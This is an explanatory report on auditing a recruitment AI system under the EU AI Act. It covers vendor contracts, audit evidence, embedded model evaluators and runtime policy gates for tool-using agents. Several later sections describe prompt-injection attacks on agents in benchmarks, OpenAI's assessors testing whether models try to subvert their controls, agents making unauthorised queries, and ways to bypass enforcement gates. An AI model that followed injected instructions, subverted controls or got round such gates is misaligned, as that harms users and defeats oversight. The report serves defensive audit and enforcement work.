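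The employer might instead rely on Article 25(4), which requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on information and access. Its wording could cover the employer and the assistant's vendor. However, the Act does not specify how this duty fits with the vendor's exemption from helping, and a vendor that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign willingly. Without an agreement, the employer can test the assistant by replaying old applications, but it would struggle to document how the vendor built the system or when it changes.

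### What the employer cannot see

An employer that remains a deployer also depends on others for information. The software company can replace the underlying model without changing anything on the recruiter's screen. It can also edit the system prompt, the instructions that the software adds to each request and users normally cannot read. A new line telling the model to favour candidates with no career gaps could change the ranking more than a new model would.

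The Act entitles the employer to only part of this information. The employer can get the instructions for use, but providers write the technical documentation for authorities and for the bodies that certify some products. The employer is also not a party to the Article 25(4) agreement between the software company and its suppliers. It has to negotiate for the remaining information. The terms below are inferences from what an auditor would need, and the Act does not prescribe them for contracts with deployers.

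| What the employer cannot see | Contract term or provider document | What an auditor could then check |
|---|---|---|
| A change of model | Advance notice, and a version number in every log | Whether the model changed between two disputed rankings |
| The provider's tests | A summary with dates, thresholds, results and the version tested | Whether the tests cover the version and tools in use |
| The system prompt | The text itself, or notice of each edit with a digital fingerprint of the text | Whether the instructions changed, and with the full text, how |
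| Changes that the conformity assessment covers | A list of permitted settings, tools and updates | Whether the employer has made an unforeseen change |
| Logs on the provider's servers | A right to export them, including after the contract ends | Whether a complete run is still available |
| Faults that other customers report | Prompt notice of relevant incidents and corrections | Whether the employer reacted once it knew |

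A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and any edit to the text almost certainly changes the code. A vendor can use it to show that its prompt has changed without disclosing the prompt. The prompt's contents can't be read from the code, so an auditor investigating discrimination would still need the text.

These terms depend on the software company's contracts with its own suppliers. If its model supplier can replace the model without notice, the company cannot reliably promise notice to the employer. An auditor could ask the software company to confirm which duties its suppliers have accepted under Article 25(4), or to show a redacted copy of the agreement. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and their suppliers, but the Act does not provide for similar terms between providers and deployers. A free, open-source calendar connector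 falls outside Article 25(4), so the software company may have to examine the code and test it without help.

A contract clause that requires notice only of substantial modifications would miss some important changes. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that links several AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system in a planned update, which improves accuracy for elderly patients and probably does not count as substantial. But the alarms may become less reliable, because the second vendor validated them against the old scores. The vendors may not know how the hospital has connected their products, but the hospital does, so its inventory should record which systems feed which others, and its contracts should require notice of routine updates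 too.

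## Who checks the evidence, and when is it good enough?

Nearly all the records an auditor might ask for, from the hazard list to the approval log, come from the companies whose compliance is being checked. The auditor has to decide how far to trust those records, and the AI Act provides no method for this. Auditors of management systems and company accounts have worked on this problem for decades, and most of their method applies to the recruitment system.

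### Criterion, evidence and finding

ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating how far it fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, and reaches a conclusion after considering all of them.

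If the instructions for use include the rule that the system sends no rejection without a recruiter's approval, Article 26(1) makes that rule a legal criterion for the employer. Suppose the auditor obtains the mail server's list of the 412 rejections sent in October and finds matching entries in the approval log for 409. (These figures are invented.) The finding is that three rejections have no recorded approval. A recruiter may still have approved them while the log was down, so the auditor has to investigate the three cases before concluding that the employer broke the rule.

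The requirement that evidence be verifiable excludes a lot of information. For example, a recruiter's assurance that she reads every draft is relevant, but the auditor can use it only if something else supports it, such as a record of how long each draft stayed open on her screen.

Financial auditing adds two tests. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of ISA 500, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, if the employer picks fifty screenshots of approved drafts, adding another fifty does not help much.

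The relevance of evidence can depend on where the auditor starts. IAASA gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts. Checking the recorded debts would not reveal the missing ones, so the auditor looks at later payments and unpaid invoices instead. Likewise, an auditor who starts from the approval log and finds an email for every approval will not find emails that bypassed the log. The auditor found the three unexplained rejections only by starting from the mail server.

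ISA 500 covers audits of financial statements, so someone auditing an AI system can borrow from it but does not have to follow it. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which is open for comment until 15 December 2026, would update the standard's definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen its requirements for evaluating reliability. The IAASB, the international board that issues the standard, deliberately kept to general principles, so the new version is unlikely to include guidance on how to treat a log of tool calls.

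### Four kinds of evidence for the approval rule

IAASA lists some rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is, but warns that each has exceptions. Evidence from independent outside sources is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence the auditor infers, and documents are more reliable than oral statements. On that basis, the table ranks four kinds of evidence for the approval rule, from weakest to strongest.

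| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A policy document that requires approval | Management adopted the rule on a certain date | Whether anyone built the approval step or uses it |
| A configuration file with the approval step switched on | The setting at the moment someone copied the file | Whether the live system uses this file, and whether email can leave by another route |
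| A log extract for October | Each rejection in the extract had an earlier approval | Whether the extract is complete, and whether the recruiter read the draft |
| A test that the auditor repeats | The block worked in this version, in the cases tried | Other days, versions and routes |

For the test, the auditor adds a fictitious applicant, has the system draft a rejection, withholds approval, and checks on the mail server whether the email was sent. The software company presumably ran a similar test before the sale. IAASA uses the term reperformance for an auditor independently carrying out a control or procedure that the company originally performed. Reperformance ranks highest because the auditor does not have to take anyone's word for the result.

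However, the order depends on the question. A test on one afternoon in December is good evidence that the block works, but weak evidence about what happened in October. The log extract is better evidence for October, provided the auditor reconciles it with the mail server and nobody could have altered it unnoticed. The auditor also has to check whether information from the audited company is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. A log that records only the number of approvals per day would not be detailed enough, because the auditor could not match approvals to emails.

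Weak evidence can also broaden what strong evidence covers. If dated copies of the configuration show that nobody has changed the software or its settings since September, the December test is also some evidence of how the system behaved in October. This is one reason auditors get more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds than from each item alone.

Interviews and observation have a smaller role. Interviews can uncover a breach, but IAASA considers that inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide enough evidence that a control works. An auditor who watches a recruiter approve drafts sees only those approvals, and the recruiter will probably read more carefully while being watched.

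### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor also has to tell the reader how confident they are in their conclusion. Accountants use two levels of confidence, which they apply beyond financial accounts under a standard called ISAE 3000 (Revised). According to the accountancy body ICAEW, this standard can cover a broad range of subjects.

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. For example, the report might state that the system complied with the approval rule in all material respects from October to December. Limited assurance involves less work and gives less confidence. Its conclusion is worded negatively, according to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, so the report might state that nothing came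 to the auditor's attention to suggest a breach.

The two sentences sound alike, but the work behind them can be very different. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the head of recruitment, read the policy and compare monthly totals of rejections and approvals. These checks could easily miss the three unapproved emails, for example if three approved drafts were never sent and the totals matched. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would be expected to match individual emails with approvals and test the block.

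The auditor and the client should also agree before the audit what counts as material in the phrase "in all material respects". In a large company's accounts, an error of a few hundred euros is usually immaterial. The approval rule has no such tolerance, and one unapproved rejection can keep an applicant from getting a job. If they set the threshold at 1% of rejections, an employer could break the rule four times in October and still receive a clean report.

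The AI Act does not require a particular level of assurance from the provider or the employer. An employer that receives an "audit report" from its vendor has to read the conclusion to find out which level of assurance, if any, the report offers.

### Who looks before the sale

ISO distinguishes audits by who carries them out. A company audits itself in a first-party audit. A customer audits its supplier in a second-party audit, as the employer might if its contract with the software company allows. Third-party audits include certification and audits by regulators.

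Before the recruitment system goes on sale, the Act requires only the software company's own assessment, with no review by an outside body. Article 43 sets this route for all the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

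Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition, may need an outside assessment. The provider may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. Most of the standards are still in development, so many of these providers may need a notified body if nothing changes before December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the law on those products requires.

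Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and it spares small companies the cost and delay of an outside review. It also suits systems whose risks the provider understands best. But the company that decides whether two wrong rejections a year are acceptable also loses sales if they are not. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses by delegated act (Article 43(6)). A provider can also pay for outside certification under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, but this does not replace the assessment the Act requires.

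The CE marking on the recruitment system is therefore evidence that the company has declared compliance. For an auditor, it carries roughly as much weight as a signed statement from management, and less than the file that supports it.

### What authorities can demand

After the sale, a market surveillance authority can ask to see that file. Under Article 21, the provider must respond to a reasoned request with all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, and give access to the automatically generated logs under its control. Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access, remotely where appropriate, to the documentation and the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing.

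Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The code must be necessary to assess conformity, and the authority must have exhausted testing and other checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For the recruitment system, the code would help most with checking the approval rule, because ordinary software enforces it and an expert can read that software. It would help much less with the ranking, because the model produces it from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one applicant came second.

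Article 26(12) requires the employer to cooperate with the authority. Article 74(1) also extends the general powers of EU market surveillance law, including unannounced inspections, to deployers. An authority can therefore compare the vendor's test report with the records on the employer's mail server, which neither company could easily do alone. The authority must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so applicants may never see the details.

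The authority will also receive fundamental rights impact assessments from deployers such as the public hospital. The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises some tool-using systems. The July 2026 amendments gave it sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, certain biometric systems, and systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions under sectoral rules.

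New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers. It can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, find that a company has broken the rules, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments. The software company in the example buys its model from someone else, so a national authority would supervise the recruitment system. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would normally supervise it. Different authorities could therefore supervise the vendors of nearly identical tools.

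It is not yet known how often these powers will be used on high-risk systems, because the requirements do not apply until December 2027. The Commission has begun with the developers of large models, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessment in response. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who object that the most demanding obligations on such developers rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about evaluation results. The same capacity would be useful for recruitment systems, because their providers also carry out the first assessment themselves.

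### What access allows an auditor to conclude

Suppose an auditor can only use the recruitment system as a recruiter would. The auditor can submit invented CVs that differ only in the first name and compare the rankings. If the system scores these applicants differently, the auditor has solid evidence of a fault. But if the rankings match, the auditor can only conclude that these CVs revealed no difference. The auditor still doesn't know whether the system opened files from other vacancies while ranking the applicants.

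The auditor can also use the technical documentation to judge whether the company looked for the right risks and whether it set its thresholds before testing. A test copy, with permission to change its settings, lets the auditor try to provoke a breach. The auditor needs the records of real runs to see what the system did for this employer, and access to the approval process and the people in it to see whether human oversight works. An auditor who lacks one of these should narrow the conclusion accordingly. A refusal can itself count as evidence under IAASA's standard, which gives the example of managers who decline to confirm something in writing.

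Outside evaluators of the most advanced models have run into the same limits. Until recently, they often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage misses dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on procedures and controls that an evaluator cannot check by seeing only the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

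GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends that evaluators start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models behave as intended. An auditor of the recruitment system would want to examine much the same things about its monitoring and permissions.

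### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have since given outside assessors internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that assessors from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have much the same access as employees. The six-person team works with company hardware and office space. Its access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff.

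METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the content. This gives readers some protection against selective redaction, though they still have to trust METR's description of what is missing. Critics see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

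OpenAI chose a narrower arrangement. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task:

- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, with "scoped rules of access", as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
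- Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire analyses the inside of the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions that Apollo Research accepted for its reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research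 may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The attestation rule is partly sound auditing practice, since auditors also seek written confirmation of what employees tell them. But a financial auditor can use an unconfirmed remark as a lead and draw on it in forming an opinion, whereas here OpenAI can keep the remark out of the report by refusing to attest to it. The right to disclose the refusal reduces the damage, because readers would know that something is missing, though not whether it was important.

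Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not keep this promise, and AI safety researchers make the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessment based on narrow access can still be useful. A team with full access to one training run can reach a firm conclusion about that run, but cannot extend it to the rest of the company.

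A narrow task can make the work more like a conventional audit, because it gives the assessor something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI, one such claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim works much like an audit criterion, but nobody outside the two organisations has decided whether it is the right one.

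Both arrangements cover model developers, not deployers. METR's reports may help the software company decide which model to buy, but METR will not check whether a recruiter at the employer approved 412 rejections. The assessors also do not check compliance with Article 9. Nobody has announced a comparable arrangement for the thousands of organisations that will use high-risk systems, and assigning six people to each would hardly be feasible.

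### New York's published audits

New York City has tried to check deployers more cheaply by making them publish audit results. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

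The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law, although it may face a discrimination claim. In ISO's terms, the auditor collects evidence on bias but has no criterion to compare it with.

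*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how many employers complied by having 155 student investigators search for the published audit and the notice as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, the students found audit reports for 18 (4.6%) and notices for 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this definition and does not have to publish its reasons. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with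 worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors also struggled to get the data for the ratios from employers and vendors. A legal duty to have an audit did not by itself give auditors access to that data.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors' cases are unconfirmed, and the sample is small. But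 because both reviews covered the same companies, the gap probably reflects how closely each team looked more than any difference in the employers.

The AI Act avoids part of New York's problem. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its reasons before the sale and show them to an authority on request (Article 6(4)), so an inspector has a file to start from. Anyone can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. But a job applicant cannot see whether the system opened the wrong files or skipped the approval step, so complaints are likely to be a poor guide to breaches here too. The Act also does not require an ordinary private employer to commission or publish an independent audit.

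## How can a limit on the system's actions be written so that it can be checked?

A limit can be checked if two people with the same records must reach the same answer about whether the system broke it. The recruitment system's four limits are not yet precise enough for that. If a search result shows two lines of a CV from another vacancy, the software company and an auditor may disagree about whether the system has read that file. One email to fifty candidates could count once or fifty times towards the daily limit of 200.

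### Capability, permission and outcome

A capability limit states what the model could not do even if nothing stopped it, for example "the model cannot infer from a CV that an applicant is pregnant". The evidence comes from testers trying hard to make the model do this. One success refutes the claim, but even many failed attempts support it only weakly, because a better prompt or a newer model might succeed.

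A permission limit defines what the surrounding software lets the system do. Any current model can write a command that changes a salary, so the limit "it never writes to payroll" cannot depend on the model being unable to write one. The limit holds if ordinary software refuses to run the command. An auditor would want to see the rule, the system's access rights, the record of its tool calls, and the results of attempts to break the rule.

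An outcome limit sets how much harm the company tolerates, such as one rejection in 4,000 going to the wrong candidate. Software cannot enforce this limit by checking each tool call, because it cannot detect that a recruiter clicked on the wrong candidate named Novak. The evidence that the limit is met is an error rate measured over many cases in which someone has established the right answer.

All four limits of the recruitment system are permission limits. As the Novak case showed, the system can comply with all of them and still misdirect rejections. Their advantage is that they can still apply after the model changes, whereas the company has to repeat its capability tests for every new model.

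### The four limits as rules over a trace

A trace is the ordered record of a run's events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, including the tool calls, their results and any approvals. In the table, v is the vacancy that the recruiter opened, f is a file and d is a draft email.

| Limit | Rule in words | Rule in notation |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file the system reads belongs to the open vacancy | For every i: if eᵢ = read(f), then vacancy(f) = v |
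| Approval | Before a rejection goes out, a recruiter has approved that same draft | For every i: if eᵢ = send(d) and d is a rejection, then eⱼ = approve(d) for some j < i |
| Payroll | No event is a write to payroll | For every i: eᵢ ≠ write(payroll) |
| Emails | No day has more than 200 sends | For every day D: the number of i with eᵢ = send and date(eᵢ) = D is at most 200 |

The email rule needs the combined trace of all the day's runs.

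The following run breaks one of the rules. Both files belong to the open vacancy.

| i | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | read(file 204) |
| 2 | read(file 231) |
| 3 | draft(d1), a rejection for applicant 204 |
| 4 | draft(d2), a rejection for applicant 231 |
| 5 | approve(d1), by the recruiter |
| 6 | send(d1) |
| 7 | send(d2) |

Event 7 breaks the approval rule because no earlier event is approve(d2). A looser rule that only required some approval before any rejection would allow it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general form of the stricter rule: an irreversible action on any object requires a prior approval for that same object.

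This mistake also occurs in practice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into rules on tool calls. In one test, an attacker used hidden text to tell a travel assistant to create a calendar event. The policy allowed only events that the user had requested, but the rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, so the rule allowed the calendar event.

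For approvals, the identifier d has to cover the recipient and the text, or the model could change the draft after the recruiter approves it. Each approval should also work only once. The software that Yu and colleagues built uses up a confirmation when the system acts on it, so a second attempt needs a new one.

### Which limits can software enforce?

An auditor reads a trace after the event, but a program that enforces a limit has to decide whether to allow each call when it is proposed, using only the trace so far. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the extended trace still complies.

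The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which limits a program of this type can enforce. His monitor watches one execution and stops it just before a violation. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a limit only if three conditions hold:

- It is possible to judge each execution without looking at others.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
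- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a limit of this type a safety property, which requires that a specific bad thing never happens. The approval rule is a safety property because once event 7 violates it, approving d2 a minute later does not undo the violation. The rules on files and payroll are also safety properties. So is the email rule if the monitor treats the whole day as one execution, in which case the 201st email is the violation.

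An auditor can never prove from a log that the rule "Every applicant eventually receives an answer" was broken, because however long an applicant has waited, the answer could still arrive. If the rule sets a deadline of fourteen days, the auditor can check the log for violations. But a monitor still cannot enforce the deadline by blocking calls, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. Schneider makes this point about guaranteed response times.

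His result also implies that blocking more actions never breaks a safety property. A recruitment system that does nothing stays within all four limits. Evidence that a system stays within its limits is therefore hard to interpret without a figure for how much useful work it still does.

Software must also be able to determine whether the rule's conditions are met. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) separates conditions that a program can check from data, such as a file's vacancy number, from conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether a text contains personal information. Only a fallible judge, such as another model, can decide the second kind. The approval rule is of this kind because it depends on whether an email is a rejection, and a filter may miss a polite message that the position "has developed in another direction". The company could avoid the problem by requiring approval for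 every email except those that use a fixed template, such as interview invitations.

### Equal treatment is a fact about many runs

Suppose the employer adds a fifth limit, that the system treats men and women equally. One way to write this is that score(t) = score(t′) for any two runs t and t′ whose applications differ only in the applicant's sex. Because this rule compares runs, a single trace is not enough to check it. If a woman scores 62, the trace does not contain the score she would have received as a man.

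*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such limits their name. A hyperproperty permits or forbids whole sets of traces, while an ordinary rule permits or forbids individual traces. One of the paper's examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so a single run can't show whether the system meets the limit. A requirement to select men and women at equal rates can't be checked from a single decision either, since one woman's rejection is compatible with equal rates.

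If the limit is written in terms of matched applications, such as the invented CVs in an auditor's test, different scores within a match refute the claim that the system keeps to the limit, but equal scores do not prove it. If the model gives the same CV different scores on different days, the auditor needs to repeat the test before concluding that the claim is false.

A monitor is of limited help in enforcing limits that depend on comparing runs. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, show that enforcing such limits while runs arrive one after another is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every limit, although partial guarantees are possible. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this theory to language-model agents and classes their guardrails as monitors of single runs, which cannot enforce these limits.

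The company can still enforce a substitute rule that can be checked in each trace separately, such as "the model never receives a name, photograph or date of birth". This rule would stop the model from reacting to a first name, but career gaps and membership of a women's football club would give it clues about an applicant's sex. An auditor should accept a log of removed names as evidence that the company followed this rule, but not as evidence that the system treats men and women equally.

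### Enforcement outside the model

If the software company wrote the four limits into the system prompt, the prompt would change which traces are likely but would not check any of them, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). Nannini and colleagues likewise treat minimising an agent's privileges as a task to be done outside the generative model. Privilege minimisation is also within the scope of the draft European cybersecurity standard.

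The simplest way to enforce a limit is to give the system narrow credentials. If the recruitment system's account has no right to write to payroll, the payroll software rejects any write command the model produces. The file limit can be enforced similarly by giving each run a temporary credential that opens only the files for one vacancy.

An allow-list names the permitted tools, recipients and websites, and the software refuses everything else. It is safer than a list of forbidden items because a newly installed tool stays blocked until somebody adds it.

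A cap limits a total, so the email cap needs one counter, shared by all runs, that checks and increases the total in a single step. Otherwise, two runs could both read 199 and both send an email. If the company later adds a tool that buys job advertisements, a €500 prepaid card would cap the spending even if the other checks failed.

Approval gates, which hold a call until a person agrees, are harder to build because the decision depends on earlier events. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. The payroll rule depends only on the identity and the action, the approval rule also depends on the earlier steps, and the email cap depends on a count for the whole organisation.

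The gate also needs a trustworthy source for the approval. If the model could create approve(d2) by writing "the recruiter has approved this", the rule would be useless. The gate in *NOMOS* ignores the model's claims and accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. For the recruitment system, the approval event should come from the recruiter's approval screen, and the system's account should not have write access to the approval log.

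### How well policy enforcement has worked in tests

Researchers often test such gates on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In some runs, the data the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker, such as an order to send the attacker money. The tests measure how often the attacker succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack.

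*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action and checks it against logical rules before the action runs. One example rule denies any protected call that has no approval. The researchers ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked tasks five times each, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their baseline already had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

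Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of the four areas and had a small open-weight model translate it into rules. The figures for the two systems are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues used a different model and attack, and their baseline had no defence.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with the rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the rules |
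|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, all areas | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In every attacked banking run in which the agent tried to make the attacker's call, the gate refused it, so the result does not depend on the model noticing the attack. The same rules also kept successful attacks at zero when Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's model with Llama 3.3.

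The loss of usefulness varies because many of the rules test whether the user named the recipient or other target. The user often did in the banking tasks, but in Slack the agent often has legitimate reasons to use people and links it finds in messages, and the rules treat these like an attacker's. A recruitment system would have the same problem, since the addresses come from the applications and the recruiter rarely types one. If software looked up the address from an application number, as in the company's earlier fix, the gate could check the recipient without blocking ordinary rejection messages.

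Stricter rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even further. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a policy that forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. In *SPA* (2026), a similar information-flow control eliminated the few remaining successful attacks in 949 runs but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. Under the first policy, a recruitment system could take no consequential action after reading its first CV, because every CV is untrusted content.

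Enforcement can also make a system more useful. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a long written policy, Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of an airline agent's changes to bookings and other records broke the policy, compared with 2.6% when the gate was used. With the gate, the agent made a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. A gain of this size on single attempts could be chance. In the same test, Palumbo and colleagues measured a rise from 74.7% to 81.5% with stronger models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can silently spoil the task, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to complete the task correctly.

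In the experiment closest to the approval limit, a group of agents looked up drug labels in a US government database, and each agent needed approval before its first query. When Palumbo and colleagues relied on prompts, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, the agents made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct.

Both teams tested their own systems. Yu and colleagues also wrote the AgentDojo policies when they already knew the attacks, so I give more weight to their airline result, where the policy came with the benchmark. A gate with weaker rules may achieve much less. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), adding a gate before execution cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 43.6%.

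### When the rule does not match the policy

A gate enforces the rule as written, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model makes such mistakes when it translates a policy into rules. Without further checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 online shop rules could not work. One rule blocked every tool, including those for proving identity, until the customer had proved theirs.

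Customers would soon complain about that rule, but other mistakes go unnoticed. One rule checked a field called "recipient", while the email tool's field was called "recipients", so the rule never blocked anything. In the Slack test, rules with this kind of fault let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. Repairing them stopped those attacks but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the system had been able to complete some tasks only while the faulty rules blocked nothing.

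A rule can also miss some of the ways a system could take a forbidden action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if whoever writes it has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A recruiter's calendar tool, for instance, can send a cancellation with a note rejecting the candidate.

### What an auditor would ask for

The auditor needs both the rule that the software executes and the policy sentence it implements. Yu and colleagues store the original policy sentence with each rule so that a reviewer can compare them. For the approval limit, the reviewer would look for the same draft identifier in the approval and the send action.

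The auditor also needs to know which version of the rules was in force when each call was made. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports freezing the policy file and software before each test and recording their digital fingerprints. The employer could store the current rule file's fingerprint with each of the gate's decisions, which would link every logged call to the exact rules applied.

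Proving that every call passes through the check is harder. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee enforcement only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about it. FORGE does not cover a program that opens its own network connection, for example, so a tool that runs arbitrary code could bypass it. A good solution is to give the mail server's password to the gate but not the agent. The auditor can then check that the server rejects email from every other account the agent can use, and compare the server's list of sent messages with the gate's log.

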